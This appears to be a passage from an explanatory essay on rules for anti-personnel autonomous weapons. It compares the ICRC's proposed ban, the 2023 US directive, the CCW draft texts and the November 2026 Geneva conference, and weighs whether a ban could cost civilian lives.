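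The ICRC supports its proposal with the history of arms control. States have often protected people from weapons that they still allowed against objects. They banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers used against equipment. The ICRC thinks the most successful bans came before armies had begun using the weapon, as with blinding lasers and the exploding bullets that states renounced in 1868. It wants a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons to come equally early. But blinding lasers were less attractive to armies than a machine that can replace infantry, which weakens the precedent.

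### The American directive and existing law

The United States has a policy on autonomous weapons but no ban. The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. Weapons must also finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

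Under the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt, but only if they target objects. A weapon designed to select people would therefore have to go through the review. The officials could approve it, and the deputy secretary could waive the review if the military need were urgent. The directive does not settle the case of the man in the trench in advance, and the department can rewrite it without anyone else's approval.

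Other governments hold that existing law is enough. Russia argued this at the review conference in November 2026, according to Jurist. On this view, existing law already covers the soldier with the lowered rifle. If the attacker should recognise him as hors de combat, nobody may attack him, whatever the weapon. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review whether new weapons are lawful.

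This approach has the advantage that a better machine could pass a review that a worse one would fail. The ICRC replies that legal reviews are essential but insufficient, because states disagree about what limits the existing rules imply. One government might find a weapon that misses one surrender in twenty unlawful, while another might approve and buy it. A rule that relies on investigating unlawful strikes afterwards also works badly here, since missed surrenders may never be discovered.

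The table applies these rules, and Sparrow's tight leash, to two doubtful cases.

| Rule | Soldier who lowers his rifle | Tank crew starting to climb out |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC's proposal | No autonomous weapon may target him | A weapon may target the tank within the limits on time, area and supervision |
| US directive (2023) | A weapon may target soldiers like him if senior officials have approved it | The same, with no senior review for some supervised defensive weapons |
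| Existing law alone | Each state judges whether the weapon can lawfully be used against soldiers | Each state judges whether the weapon can lawfully be used against tanks |
| Sparrow's tight leash | The user must have been watching him, and seen no sign of surrender, at launch | The user must have been watching the tank, and seen no sign of surrender, at launch |

The ICRC and Sparrow differ most over weapons with very short flights. Suppose an operator watches five riflemen firing from a ditch and sends a drone at them. Jamming cuts the link for the last ten seconds, and the drone chooses which of the five to hit, only moments after the operator judged them all to be fighting. Sparrow's reasoning would probably permit this, since the operator knew more about the men than a gunner usually knows about the people his shell will kill. The ICRC's ban would forbid it in all circumstances.

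### What a supplier can refuse

Companies can set their own limits. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Anthropic's language models for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to supply them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. He held to both refusals although the department threatened to stop using the company's products and to label it a supply chain risk. He offered to work with the department on research to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but said that it had not accepted.

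The department's position resembles the view that existing law is enough, because the department would let a supplier insist only on lawful use. Amodei's position is closer to Sparrow's than to the ICRC's. His stated objection would disappear if the models became reliable enough and had proper oversight, whereas the ICRC also considers anti-personnel autonomous weapons ethically unacceptable.

A supplier's refusal can delay a use that the law might allow, and it puts pressure on the buyer to produce evidence, but it can't do much more. An army can go to another company or download a model whose weights are public, and a weapon that matches shapes and heat to a target profile doesn't need a language model.

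### The draft treaty text

Diplomats have been trying to write common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons worked from 2024 to 2026 on a "set of elements" that could become a new agreement.

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits using these weapons to attack civilians or civilian objects, but has no equivalent sentence about people hors de combat. A surrendering soldier would have to rely on the general requirement to obey humanitarian law, including the rule of distinction, and on a clause that keeps combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity". His legal rights stay the same, but the draft's practical measures were mostly written to protect civilians, and none requires a weapon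 to be able to recognise surrender.

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A human must assess the legal obligations, especially as they apply to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning as it operates. An officer could apparently do all this before launch, and none of these measures requires anyone to look at the target before the weapon fires.

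Restricting the weapons to "military objects", as the draft told states to do, would have helped him more. The stated purpose was to protect civilians, but the restriction would also have stopped the weapons from targeting anyone. A restriction of this kind was no longer in the text by July 2026. The ICRC welcomed the July draft as a strong basis for negotiations, and praised its detailed measures on human control and its requirement to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions. But it said that the lack of an anti-personnel ban and the removal of the limit to objects that are military by nature significantly undermined the text, and it asked states to add the ban and restore the limit.

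The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, examines the report's definition of these systems, which covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable of" finding and striking a target without a human operator. Sari points out that in a network of sensors and computers, this could include equipment that is not a weapon, because it might feed data to one. The definition also seems to cover a weapon that normally requires a person's permission but can work without it. If so, an army could not avoid the rules by adding a permission button and switching it off in battle.

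States agreed on the wording about human judgement but not on what it requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the adoption that it would join the consensus on the understanding that this wording set no standard beyond existing law and did not demand constant, direct human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the report for not reflecting all the progress the experts had made, but considers it enough to start negotiating a treaty.

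### The November 2026 conference

Support for negotiations had been growing. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

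The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Jurist reports that they mainly argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

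The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, states had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed sure what that was. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text had been reduced to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three.

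States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group of experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look elsewhere. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more than the verb "elaborate", because the experts could now meet their mandate with a document that forbids nothing new.

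States could write a treaty outside the convention, so that no single government could veto it. They did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after deciding the convention's restrictions were too weak. The number of mine victims has fallen greatly since, but the ICRC acknowledges that some military powers will not give up mines before their potential adversaries do. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would have the same weakness. For now, soldiers facing these weapons have the protection of existing law and of whatever policy their enemy has adopted.

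### If the alternative is a bomb

The main objection to a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons is that it could get people killed. Suppose enemy riflemen are firing from a house with a family in the cellar, and jamming has cut all the radio links. A commander could shell the house, or send in a small drone that shoots only people who are firing rifles. The drone would probably spare the family. A ban would forbid using the drone, but shelling the house would still be lawful if the target were important enough. Wood makes the same point by comparing a drone with a guided bomb in a city.

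The ICRC's account of the law gives this objection some support. Under that account, the duty to take precautions may require a commander to use another weapon if an autonomous one would prevent people from intervening to reduce civilian harm. But the duty is to reduce the harm, and in the house the autonomous weapon is the one that does so. An absolute ban would therefore sometimes stop a commander from using the weapon safest for civilians.

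Such cases may be less common than they seem. The commander might be able to wait, or use a drone that a person controls through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. An army that buys thousands of autonomous drones will also use them in places where it would otherwise have sent infantry, or nobody. The people there would gain nothing from the drones being better than bombs.

Supporters of a ban also have to consider the ICRC's warning that, once an army has bought these weapons, governments could use them in policing, armed groups could acquire them and anyone could modify them. States accepted a similar trade-off when they banned blinding lasers but left bullets lawful, even though some soldiers would rather be blinded than killed. The comparison is limited because blinding a soldier doesn't save civilians, as an autonomous weapon might. No one has estimated how many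 more or fewer civilians would die under an anti-personnel ban.

A narrower rule could keep some of the benefit by allowing an autonomous weapon to target people only if they are firing, someone was observing them when it was launched, the flight lasts a minute or two, and the realistic alternative is a heavier weapon. This combines one of the target limits that Sparrow discusses with his tight leash. The drone could enter the ditch where the five riflemen are, and perhaps the house, but no one could send the vehicle round the bend of the trench to look for targets. If the vehicle met the soldier with the lowered rifle anyway, it would have to hold its fire.

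Enforcing that rule would be difficult. One change of settings could turn the permitted drone into one that hunts anybody, and outsiders could not see which setting was in use when it killed someone. Commanders would also be tempted to claim that they would otherwise have used a bomb. The convention's parties tried detailed restrictions on anti-personnel mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and most states then decided that only a ban would be enough. Mines did much of their harm by staying in the ground for years after the soldiers had left. A drone with a half-hour battery cannot wait that long, so restrictions might work better this time. They would work better still if each weapon recorded its sensor data before firing and the army had to show those records to outsiders.
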